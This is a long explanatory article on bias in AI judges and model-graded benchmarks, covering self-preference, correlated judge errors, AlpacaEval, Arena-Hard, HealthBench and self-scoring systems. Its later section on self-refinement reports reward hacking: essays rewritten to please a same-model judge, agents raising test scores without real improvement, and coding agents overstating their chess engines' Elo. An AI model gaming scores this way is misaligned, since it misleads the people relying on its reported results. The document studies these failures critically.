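Two smaller tests found no clear favouritism. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges using GPT-5.6 Luna gave Luna's answers 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. The Sonnet judges' average scores for the two sets of answers differed by 0.003. Because the test included one model per family, it could not separate self-preference from family preference.

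*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used judges from the GPT and Gemini families to compare explanations of how neural networks work internally. It found no consistent advantage for models judged by their own family, but the results differed between its two measures.

| Measure | Judge | GPT-5.4's explanations | Gemini's explanations | Gemini's lead |
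|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description quality | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Description quality | Gemini 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Task accuracy | Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

The change in Gemini's lead over GPT between the two judges gives their combined bonus. It is 0.11 for task accuracy, in the direction that family preference predicts, and −0.03 for description quality, slightly in the opposite direction. Gemini's explanations scored higher than GPT's under both judges on both measures, so the bias did not change their order.

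### Comparing the sizes

Studies that count wins can be compared by how many percentage points one judge adds to a related model's win rate. A leakage score on AlpacaEval is roughly the gap between the win rates two judges give the same student model. If both judges are equally biased and the students are about equally good, each judge's shift is half the score. The last column converts each percentage point to about 7 Elo points, as before.

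| Answers being judged | Published figure | Shift per judge | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own student (Li and colleagues) | 18.4% | 9.2 points | 64 |
| Student of a relative in the same series (Li and colleagues) | 7.6% | 3.8 points | 26 |
| Student of a relative in a different series (Li and colleagues) | 2.2% | 1.1 points | 8 |
| A relative (Awuni and colleagues) | 6.7 points | 5.0 points | 35 |

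On these figures, training a model on a judge's answers can inflate its score more than belonging to the judge's family does. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, and the half-point rule may have lowered the last figure.

The other two main results cannot be converted to this scale without more information. A bonus of 0.02 in Spiliopoulou's scores could change many wins or few, depending on how close the competing answers are. Converting Pombal's ratios would require the underlying error rates, because doubling a rate of 1% adds far fewer wrong verdicts than doubling a rate of 20%.

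### Three judges from one family

Averaging several judges reduces error most when their mistakes are independent. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of this many independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three judges count as three independent judges when their errors are uncorrelated, and as one when they always make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations on two sets of answer pairs with known preferences.

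| Judges | RewardBench: correlation | RewardBench: independent judges | PKU-SafeRLHF: correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF: independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.64 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.60 | 1.37 |

Together, the three Gemini judges supplied fewer than two independent opinions, but judges from three different companies supplied even fewer. In a separate group of smaller open-weight judges, errors were less correlated within families than between them on RewardBench, but more correlated within families on another dataset.

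*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result with nine judges from seven families. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. This made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and at that correlation no number of judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

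Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. This matters most for very accurate judges, which make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels and found little effect on the correlation, but their open-weight judges were already wrong about a third of the time.

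Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models and decision models, another kind of judge, make correlated errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could a tendency to apply the grading criteria too literally or to avoid giving top marks.

When judges make the same errors, a panel's verdict looks more certain than it is. In up to 28% of Hossain's test comparisons, one set of answers looked significantly better when every vote counted as separate evidence, but not when each question counted once.

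Family preference is a separate problem, and mixing judges from different families does reduce it. If three Gemini judges each raise Gemini's win rate by 5 points, their average also raises it by 5. If only one of the three judges is from the Gemini family and the others are neutral, the average increase falls to 1.7 points. Mixing families can also help when one model checks another's verdict. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), adding a second Qwen model to check a Qwen judge raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% on questions with a misleading appeal to authority. GPT-4o worked better than Qwen as the checker on three of the four biases tested.

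A mixed panel can still keep part of the bias. In the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's own answers from 20 to 4.2. The five judges also agreed more often than chance on tests that every model's code had failed, which means they wrongly passed some of the same failures.

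## Benchmarks graded by a model

A benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of verdicts, which removes most of the random error in single verdicts but not any bias the judge has toward related models. Whether that bias changes a published ranking depends partly on how the benchmark turns verdicts into scores. In one common design, the judge compares each answer with a stored answer from a baseline model. In another, it checks each answer against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria.

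### Comparison with a fixed baseline

AlpacaEval, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2023, consists of 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. The model under test responds to each one. A judge model then reads that response and a baseline model's response, in random order, and picks the better one. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline, which scores 50% by definition.

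The first version of AlpacaEval used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the baseline. Version 2 replaced both with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge now compares every model's answers with its own.

AlpacaEval validated its original judge, GPT-4, on about 650 instructions, each with verdicts from four crowd workers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time. A single worker agreed with the majority of the other three only 65.7% of the time, partly because people were less consistent than GPT-4. But a rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time. AlpacaEval also warns that the workers often favoured style over factual accuracy, so agreement with them is weak evidence that a judge can identify good answers.

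Length had a large effect on scores. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when the developers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected for this with a regression that predicts each verdict from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero gives a corrected win rate, which for GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

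"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" suggests that its regression method, which corrects for answer length, could also correct other biases, including self-preference. Self-preference would be harder to correct, because a model's answers vary in length but its relationship to the judge is the same for every answer. The regression would therefore need verdicts from a second, unrelated judge.

Arena-Hard, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses harder questions. As *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* explains, the researchers started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored the prompts on seven qualities, such as complexity and specificity, and the researchers drew 500 from the highest-scoring groups. GPT-4 Turbo is also the default judge, and the baseline is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.

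The judge first writes its own answer to the question, then rates its preference between the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It sees each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model for about $20. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into win rates. If the judge's own answer is wrong, it could favour a related model that made the same mistake.

The Berkeley team validated Arena-Hard against Chatbot Arena's ranking of 20 models. Each pair of models scored 1 if both rankings separated them with confidence and in the same order, −1 if in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking could not separate them. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard but only 26.6% for the older MT-Bench, even though MT-Bench's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.90. A high correlation across models of very different strength is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark can rank models of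 similar strength.

Neither of the universities that developed AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard was ranking its own commercial flagship model. Stanford's Alpaca 7B won 2.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons before length correction. However, three Arena-Hard researchers helped build Athene-70B, which is fifth on the benchmark's published leaderboard.

Both original benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, a profile of AlpacaEval's code, describes the project as stale, with no changes for about a year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results for 72 models against the GPT-4-0314 baseline, with OpenAI's o1-mini from 2024 in first place. Arena-Hard now has a second version, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists o3-mini at exactly 50%, which suggests that o3-mini is the new baseline.

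### Why the baseline is only half an anchor

A stored baseline answer gives every model the same point of comparison. But the judge still decides which answer is better, and its bias can differ depending on which model it is scoring.

Suppose two models each answer 500 questions. An unrelated judge would give model A a 58% win rate against the baseline and model B 60%. The actual judge comes from model A's developer and adds 3 percentage points to the win rate of any related model, which changes 15 of the 500 verdicts. Model A now has 305 wins to model B's 300, so A ranks above B. In Elo terms, A goes from 14 points behind to 7 points ahead.

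| Judge | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to any model | 58% | 60% | B by 2 |
| Related to A | 61% | 60% | A by 1 |
| Related to A and the baseline | 58% | 57% | A by 1 |
| Replacement, related to B | 58% | 63% | B by 5 |

The models' answers are the same in every row. In the third row, the baseline's bonus cancels model A's bonus and lowers model B's score. Model A's score is therefore correct, but the two models are still ranked in the wrong order.

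With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily decide the order in a single test. With 50,000, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and a judge related to A would almost certainly rank A first.

A three-point bonus could matter on a real leaderboard. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo scored the top five models within 1.7 points of one another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 79.3%, followed by three OpenAI models at 79.2%, 78.0% and 77.9%, and Athene-70B at 77.6%. If GPT-4 Turbo gave the OpenAI models 3 extra points, Claude's true lead over the best of them would be 3.1 points instead of 0.1.

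Scores from different versions of a benchmark cannot be compared when both the baseline and the judge have been replaced. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 23.6% on the second, before length correction. In the second version, GPT-4 faced a much stronger baseline and no longer judged its own answers. The two scores alone are not enough to work out how much each change contributed to the drop.

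Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the judge. They kept GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and had three judges compare the same four models with it.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

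The models ranked in the same order each time, and AlpacaEval's developers cite this as a reason to worry less about self-preference than about length. But these models differ widely in strength, and the gaps between them varied greatly with the judge. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 15.1 points when Claude was the judge and by 2.0 when Mistral was, so two models closer in strength could have swapped places.

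Some of this movement has causes other than self-preference. When Mistral Large replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge, its own rating rose 94 Elo points relative to the baseline, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose 92. Mistral's judgments may have been less decisive, which would move every win rate towards 50%. Claude 3 Opus shows clearer signs of bias, because as judge it gave itself a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did and gave the other three models lower ones.

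The Berkeley team tried four judges on Arena-Hard and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's.

| Judge | Agreement on pairs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 0.95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini together | 91.5% | 0.97 |

GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards OpenAI's models was small. Compared with the human ranking, GPT-4 Turbo placed five GPT models an average of 0.6 places too high and four Claude models 0.8 places too low. Adding Gemini put the GPT models an average of 0.4 places too low and the Claude models 0.4 places too high, but it moved Claude 2.1 from one place too low to three places too high.

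### Grading against a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. The judge model decides whether the tested model's reply meets each criterion, one at a time. Each criterion has a number of points, which the judge does not see. Criteria that describe faults, such as giving dangerous advice, carry negative points.

Suppose a conversation has three positive criteria worth 8, 7 and 5 points, and one fault worth −6. A reply that meets the first two criteria but commits the fault earns 9 of the 20 available points, or 45%. If the judge misses the fault, the reply scores 75%. One wrong verdict can therefore change a conversation's score by 30 percentage points, although it barely changes the benchmark's overall score.

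OpenAI grades HealthBench with its own GPT-4.1, and its own o3 model ranked first in the launch results, with 60%. OpenAI validated the grader against physicians' verdicts on some of the same criteria. On that validation set, five judges tested by Pombal and colleagues scored between 0.61 and 0.68 on a measure that penalises both wrong passes and wrong failures, where 1 would be perfect. These scores are in the range OpenAI had reported for good judges, but judges with such scores could still make many errors that favour one model.

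A rubric might seem to leave less room for favouritism, especially if its criteria are objective. Two of the tests by Pombal and colleagues described earlier used criteria that a program could check. One was IFEval, which tests instruction-following on 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The other was LiveCodeBench, a coding test in which the judge predicted whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. The same twelve models answered the questions and graded all the answers.

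The bias remained. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 coding tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9% of failures for models from other families. The ratio of 20 mentioned earlier compares these two rates.

This large ratio has only a modest effect on the benchmark score because GPT-5 rarely failed. The 128 wrong passes raise GPT-5's score by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5 judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures less accurately than other models', and its wrong passes there raise Claude's score by about 0.9 points. GPT-5's lead over Claude would therefore grow from 9.1 points to about 10.4, ignoring any correct programs that GPT-5 wrongly failed.

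The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the twelve judges overrated their own answers more than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on seven wrong passes. More reasoning did not reduce the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% at higher reasoning settings, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

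Among the open-weight models, judges showed considerably more self-preference when choosing between two answers than when checking answers against a rubric. Giving each answer a single overall score produced about as much bias as using a rubric.

### HealthBench rankings under different judges

For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues calculated how far each judge moved each model's total score from the reference, the five-model majority vote described earlier. They then subtracted the judge's average shift to remove general leniency. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points, and the small Gemma 3 4B raised its own by 10.9.

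Adding these shifts to the reference scores gives the ranking each judge would have produced. The table includes seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Reference panel | GPT-5 judging | Gemma 3 4B judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.8 | 58.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0 | 61.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.6 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.2 | 54.7 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
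| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.7 | 45.6 | 58.6 |

With Gemma 3 4B as the judge, GPT-5 falls from first to fourth, and Gemma 3 4B climbs from tenth of twelve to fifth, well ahead of both Claude models. Family preference is a more likely explanation for much of this change than poor judging. Gemma 3 4B is a poor judge that disagreed with the reference on 29% of criteria, and poor judges tend to narrow the gaps between scores, which would raise the scores of all weak models. But all three Gemma models gained, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about as weak on the reference scale, lost 5 points.

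GPT-5 would rank first with or without its bonus, but when it is the judge, its lead over the next model grows from 8 points to 14. It also ranks Claude Sonnet 4.5 above Gemma 3 12B, reversing the reference order, although it is related to neither model. Changing the judge can therefore reorder models even without family preference.

The reference is itself a panel of models that includes gpt-oss-120b, a relative of GPT-5, so the panel may share some of GPT-5's preferences. When the researchers removed each judge's own family from the panel, GPT-5's self-preference ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67. Without physicians' verdicts on the same answers, nobody can tell how much of GPT-5's 4.6 points is undeserved.

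Judges favoured their own answers more on some criteria than on others. The clearest increases were on emergency referrals and global health, where grading its own answer raised a judge's odds of a lenient mistake by roughly twice the factor seen on other topics. The estimate for communication was even larger, at about 6.5 times, but the plausible range runs from 1.1 to 38. On IFEval, dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced the bias.

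The majority vote of five families that lowered GPT-5's coding ratio did the same for three of the panel's other four members.

| Model whose answers are graded | Coding, own verdict | Coding, panel | IFEval, own verdict | IFEval, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
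| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.19 |

None of the IFEval changes was statistically clear. In coding, weaker models' mistakes tend to be easier to spot, so a fair panel would wrongly pass fewer of them. The low coding ratios for Llama and Gemma therefore do not show that the panel was biased against them.

### GDPval's experts and its automated grader

OpenAI instead uses human graders for the public tasks in GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Professionals from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average.

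In OpenAI's benchmark, human experts compared the models' work with human work, so family preference between models cannot affect the result. A competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, came first, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human work. Claude did especially well on appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because an expert might have recognised a model by its style, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

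Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An overall agreement rate cannot show whether a grader favours its maker's models. Suppose the grader assesses 100 pieces of GPT-5's work and disagrees with the experts on 34. If the disagreements split evenly, GPT-5's win rate stays the same, but if 20 favour GPT-5 and 14 favour the human, it rises by 6 points. Checking for this requires separate agreement figures for each developer's models.

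OpenAI still recommends human grading and does not offer automated results for every public task. Patwardhan and colleagues add that stronger models could eventually replace the human baseline. If the automated grader then judged the outputs, GDPval would have the same weakness as AlpacaEval.

### Human votes and their distortions

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site calculates ratings from all the votes, so no model acts as judge. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models and leaderboards in October 2026, including a leaderboard that measures agents' reliability in real work sessions.

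Arena's ratings come from human votes, so they avoid a model judge's bias toward related models, but Dubois and colleagues note that voters may reward an answer's presentation over its accuracy. Arena's developers offer a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, using a regression similar to AlpacaEval's. This removes the measured effects of those features, but not a general preference for answers that are pleasant or sound confident.

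Developers can tune a model to these tastes. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, not the version it released. Arena then announced policy changes to prevent similar confusion, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

Private testing adds a selection effect like the one at Leela Zero's gate. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally strong and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would be overrated by about 20 points on average. New votes after release would remove that error, but not an advantage gained by choosing the variant that best suited the voters' tastes.

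Models also receive different numbers of votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboards, gives extra weight to votes on models with fewer comparisons. This treats the models more equally, but it doesn't make their ratings as precise as more votes would.

Model-graded benchmarks can inherit these distortions. Arena-Hard took both its questions and its main validation from Chatbot Arena, and the strongest evidence for length-controlled AlpacaEval is a correlation of 0.98 with Arena's ranking. If voters and a model judge both overrate confident but inaccurate answers, their rankings will agree closely and both will be wrong. GDPval's experts are better placed to catch such errors, but each comparison takes them more than an hour, so they can grade far fewer answers.

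## AI systems that score and revise their own work

Some AI systems write several drafts, keep the one that a judge scores highest and revise it. The judge's errors then affect what the system produces, because the system tends to keep drafts that the judge overrates. In a benchmark, the judge grades finished answers, so its errors affect the reported results but not the answers themselves.

### How selection collects errors

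Suppose the quality of ten drafts varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's errors vary by the same amount, independently of quality. If someone averages the ten scores, the errors mostly cancel. If the system keeps the draft with the highest score, that score will be about 2.18 points above average (1.54, the expected highest of ten draws from a normal distribution, times √2). Half of those 2.18 points are quality and half are error. For errors of this kind:

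real share of the gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

The chosen draft is 1.09 points better than average, but its score is above average by twice that amount. Choosing from 100 drafts raises the gain in quality to 1.77 points and the gain in score to 3.55, so both quality and inflation increase.

If the error was random, grading the chosen draft again removes it, and the second score would be 1.09 points above average. But if the judge always overrates ornate prose, for example, the second score will be as inflated as the first. Each revision can then add more ornament, and once the system runs out of real improvements, any further gain in score is error. The score can keep rising even if the added ornament makes the text worse.

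### Essays that improved only for their judge

A system is reward hacking when it raises its score without getting better at the intended task. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. The two copies did this five times per essay, and the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

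Human graders used the same written criteria as the models. Three people graded each version, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay, so graders could not reward an essay for having changed since the last round.

GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones as the rewriting went on and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation, of the four criteria, kept improving in both sets of scores. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

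One published example is an essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The judge gave the first rewrite 7 for depth. The other copy then reworded the opening paragraph and added two closing sentences about what the experience had taught the writer about leadership, and the judge raised the depth score to 9. In the next round the essay was unchanged, but the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7. Some of the judge's scores in this example therefore reflected a preference for stated lessons, and some were noise.

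Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies fell for the same shortcuts because they were the same model. Shared weaknesses cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers also had a third copy grade each essay without the preceding conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

The gap between model and human scores seems to depend on the conversation history. It appeared when the judge and the writer could see the same number of earlier versions, and it was larger with three versions than with one. When one copy saw three and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A judge may give credit when it can see that its own advice was followed, though the experiment did not test this explanation. It also never paired two different models, so it cannot show whether a judge from another developer would have drifted in the same way.

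A score can mislead a system even if no language model awards it. In an earlier version of their work on coding agents, *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly revise programs to raise an easily computed test score. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the test score without improving performance on the real task, as did 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems.

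Selection by score does not always make this worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite the software around their own language model, where rewrites are kept based on a numeric grade. On 38 test cases of a kind not used in the selection, the first agent hacked its reward in 55%, a later one in 39% and the last in 32%, compared with 39% for a version designed by people. The fall from 55% to 32% is about nine cases, only just more than chance would explain, and the researchers could not identify which rewrites caused it. But if the grade had mainly favoured reward hacking, the rate would have risen.

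### Training on the model's own grades

Self-rewarding training uses a model's grades to change the model itself, which the essay experiment did not do. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, starting from Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and repeated the process with the improved model.

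GPT-4, which is outside Llama's lineage, judged the comparisons. The second version won 55.5% of its comparisons with the first and lost 11.7%. The third won 47.7% against the second and lost 12.5%. If ties count as half a win, these results correspond to leads of 163 and 128 Elo points, or 291 in total.

The gain was about half as large against a fixed opponent. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% for the first version to 20.4% for the third, a gain of 147 Elo points. The two comparisons used different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure inflation exactly, but the pattern resembles Leela Zero's results against ELF.

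Even the 147 points may overstate the improvement. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552 over the same period, and length alone can raise an AlpacaEval score. On tests with fixed answers, such as school mathematics problems, the third version did about as well as the first or slightly worse. The training data contained few problems of that kind, so these tests do not rule out a real gain in answering everyday requests.

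The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs of answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. This is encouraging, because a judge that got worse with each round would increasingly mislead the training of later versions. But the human rankings covered answers from an existing dataset, not the longer answers the model itself was writing by then.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

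Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025), uses Elo ratings to decide which scientific ideas to develop. A scientist enters a research goal, and several agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model propose hypotheses. Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their ratings after each comparison. It uses a simulated debate for the leading hypotheses and a shorter comparison for the rest. Other agents then combine and refine the highest-rated hypotheses, and the results enter the same ranking as new hypotheses.

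The researchers gave the system 203 research goals and found that the best rating and the average of the ten best rose as it computed for longer. Two things would make the top ratings rise even if refinement didn't improve the hypotheses. A hypothesis good enough for a rating of 1,400 still starts at 1,200 and needs time to win enough comparisons. The highest rating also rises as the number of hypotheses grows. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, the best of 10 hypotheses will be about 154 points above average and the best of 100 about 251.

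Gottweis and colleagues acknowledged that the ratings come from the system's own evaluation and not from an independent standard. They made several outside checks.

One test used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. This is the most direct test of the ratings, but judging an answer to a question that experts have already settled is easier than judging an untested hypothesis.

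In another check, experts compared the co-scientist's output with that of other models on 11 research goals. On average, they preferred the co-scientist's output and gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. With so few goals, the comparison is weak evidence of whether a hypothesis rated 1,500 is better than one rated 1,400.

The researchers also tested some of the system's suggestions in the laboratory. Several of the drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in a dish. In a separate test, its top-ranked explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species matched a finding that a team at Imperial College London had not yet published. These results show that the system can produce useful hypotheses, but not whether its ratings identify the useful ones. Human experts had helped to choose the drugs, and a laboratory would also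 have to test some low-rated hypotheses for comparison.

### Chess engines that overrated themselves

A system that scores its own work has a better check in chess, because it can test an engine it writes against existing engines. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write 34 chess engines across 17 programming languages. For 30 of the engines, the agents set up matches against Stockfish without being asked, and they used the results to decide which changes to keep and when to stop.

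The researchers then measured the engines themselves, using five reference engines with known ratings and giving each player two minutes per game plus one second per move. Some engines were too weak to win a game, so the researchers rated those by adding games among the 34 engines and fitting all the results together.

| Engine | Agent's estimate | External rating | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
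| Rocq | 1,500 | 1,499 | 1 |
| Ruby, by Claude Code | 1,840 | 1,753 | 87 |
| Java, by Claude Code | 2,212 | 2,096 | 116 |
| Rust, second attempt by Claude Code | 1,879 | 1,989 | −110 |
| C, stronger of two | 1,997 | 1,440 | 557 |
| Ruby, by Codex | 920 | 1,346 | −426 |
| x86-64 assembly | 2,481 | 1,403 | 1,078 |

Of the 23 engines with both ratings, four had estimates within 150 points of their external ratings, 17 had estimates more than 150 points too high, and two had estimates more than 150 points too low. The median estimate was 283 points too high. An engine overrated by that much would score about 16%, instead of the predicted 50%, against an opponent whose external rating equalled the engine's estimate. The assembly engine would score about one point in 500 games against an opponent matched to its estimate in the same way.

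Acher and Jézéquel's tables do not support their count for the 15 engines whose agents wrote their own script for estimating Elo. They write that four of the 15 estimates were close and eleven were 200 to 1,100 points too high. But two of the four close estimates were for engines without such a script, the ones in Rocq and Java, and four of the 15 engines with a script lack one of the two ratings. Of the other eleven estimates, two were accurate, seven were 264 to 1,078 points too high, and two were too low.

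These errors came from how the agents used Stockfish, an outside opponent, rather than from self-play. Stockfish has a setting that limits its strength to a chosen Elo rating, and the agents assumed that rating was accurate. On the researchers' hardware, Stockfish played at about 2050 when set to 2400 and at about 2150 when set to 2600. An engine that matched the 2400 setting would therefore be about 350 points weaker than it appeared.

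Most agents also allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds per move. At that speed, a simple engine that always looks a few moves ahead is at less of a disadvantage against an opponent that would search deeper with more time.

The third cause was too few games, typically 10 to 30 against each opponent. Acher and Jézéquel put the resulting standard error at about 300 Elo points, which seems too high for a close match. By the Elo formula, an evenly split 20-game match without draws gives a standard error of about 78 points, and 300 is roughly the full width of the 95% confidence interval. The agents reported a single number with no margin of error.

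Playing too few games should make estimates too low about as often as too high, so chance cannot explain why 17 were too high and only two too low. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the agents' original tests for 11 engines, with 953 games in all. Nine of the new results were within 150 points of the agent's first estimate, and the new results averaged 348 points above the external ratings.

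The error in the agents' ratings varied across the scale. Between the 2400 and 2600 settings, a nominal difference of 200 points was really about 100. According to Acher and Jézéquel, agents that tested only against these top settings could miss a real improvement of 20 points, or mistake a small change of style for a gain of 200. An inflated rating could also lead an agent to stop too early. A constant error would do little harm to the agents' decisions, since an agent could still see its estimate rise or fall. In four sessions an agent noticed its estimate drop after an optimisation had undone an earlier gain, and it usually recovered within one or two prompts.

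The agent that wrote the Rocq engine tested more carefully. It played 100 games against each of three Stockfish settings (1320, 1500 and 1700), gave most weight to the setting where its engine scored closest to 50%, and said the result was uncertain. The agent that wrote the second Rust engine also used several settings, with at least 100 games at each. The standard error for 100 games with a score near 50% is about 35 rating points. The low settings used for the Rocq engine also avoided the part of Stockfish's scale where the researchers had found the largest errors.

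Acher and Jézéquel call this the choice that most reliably kept estimates accurate, but they base that on only two engines. The Rocq engine's near-perfect match is also partly luck, because its external rating has a margin of error of 171 points. When the researchers added the games that the 34 engines played against each other, that rating fell to 1,315, which would make the agent's estimate 185 points too high.

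The researchers found a different problem by reading the code. Codex's first CSS engine used an existing Python chess library for the rules and the moves, and used CSS only to draw the board. Even the most careful rating would not have revealed this.

### DataTrace and its automatic referee

The chess agents had to estimate their opponents' strength. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests how well AI agents find faults in databases. It inserts a known fault, such as an out-of-date exchange rate, and records which tables and calculations connect it to the visible symptom. An agent then has to find the cause, and a program decides each contest by checking the answer.

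An attempt counts as a win only if the agent gives the correct answer and has inspected at least half of the items on the recorded path, which makes the answer "grounded" in evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol named the right cause in 68.8% of its attempts, but its answer was both correct and grounded in only 58.6%. Without the inspection requirement, lucky guesses would have raised its score by about ten percentage points.

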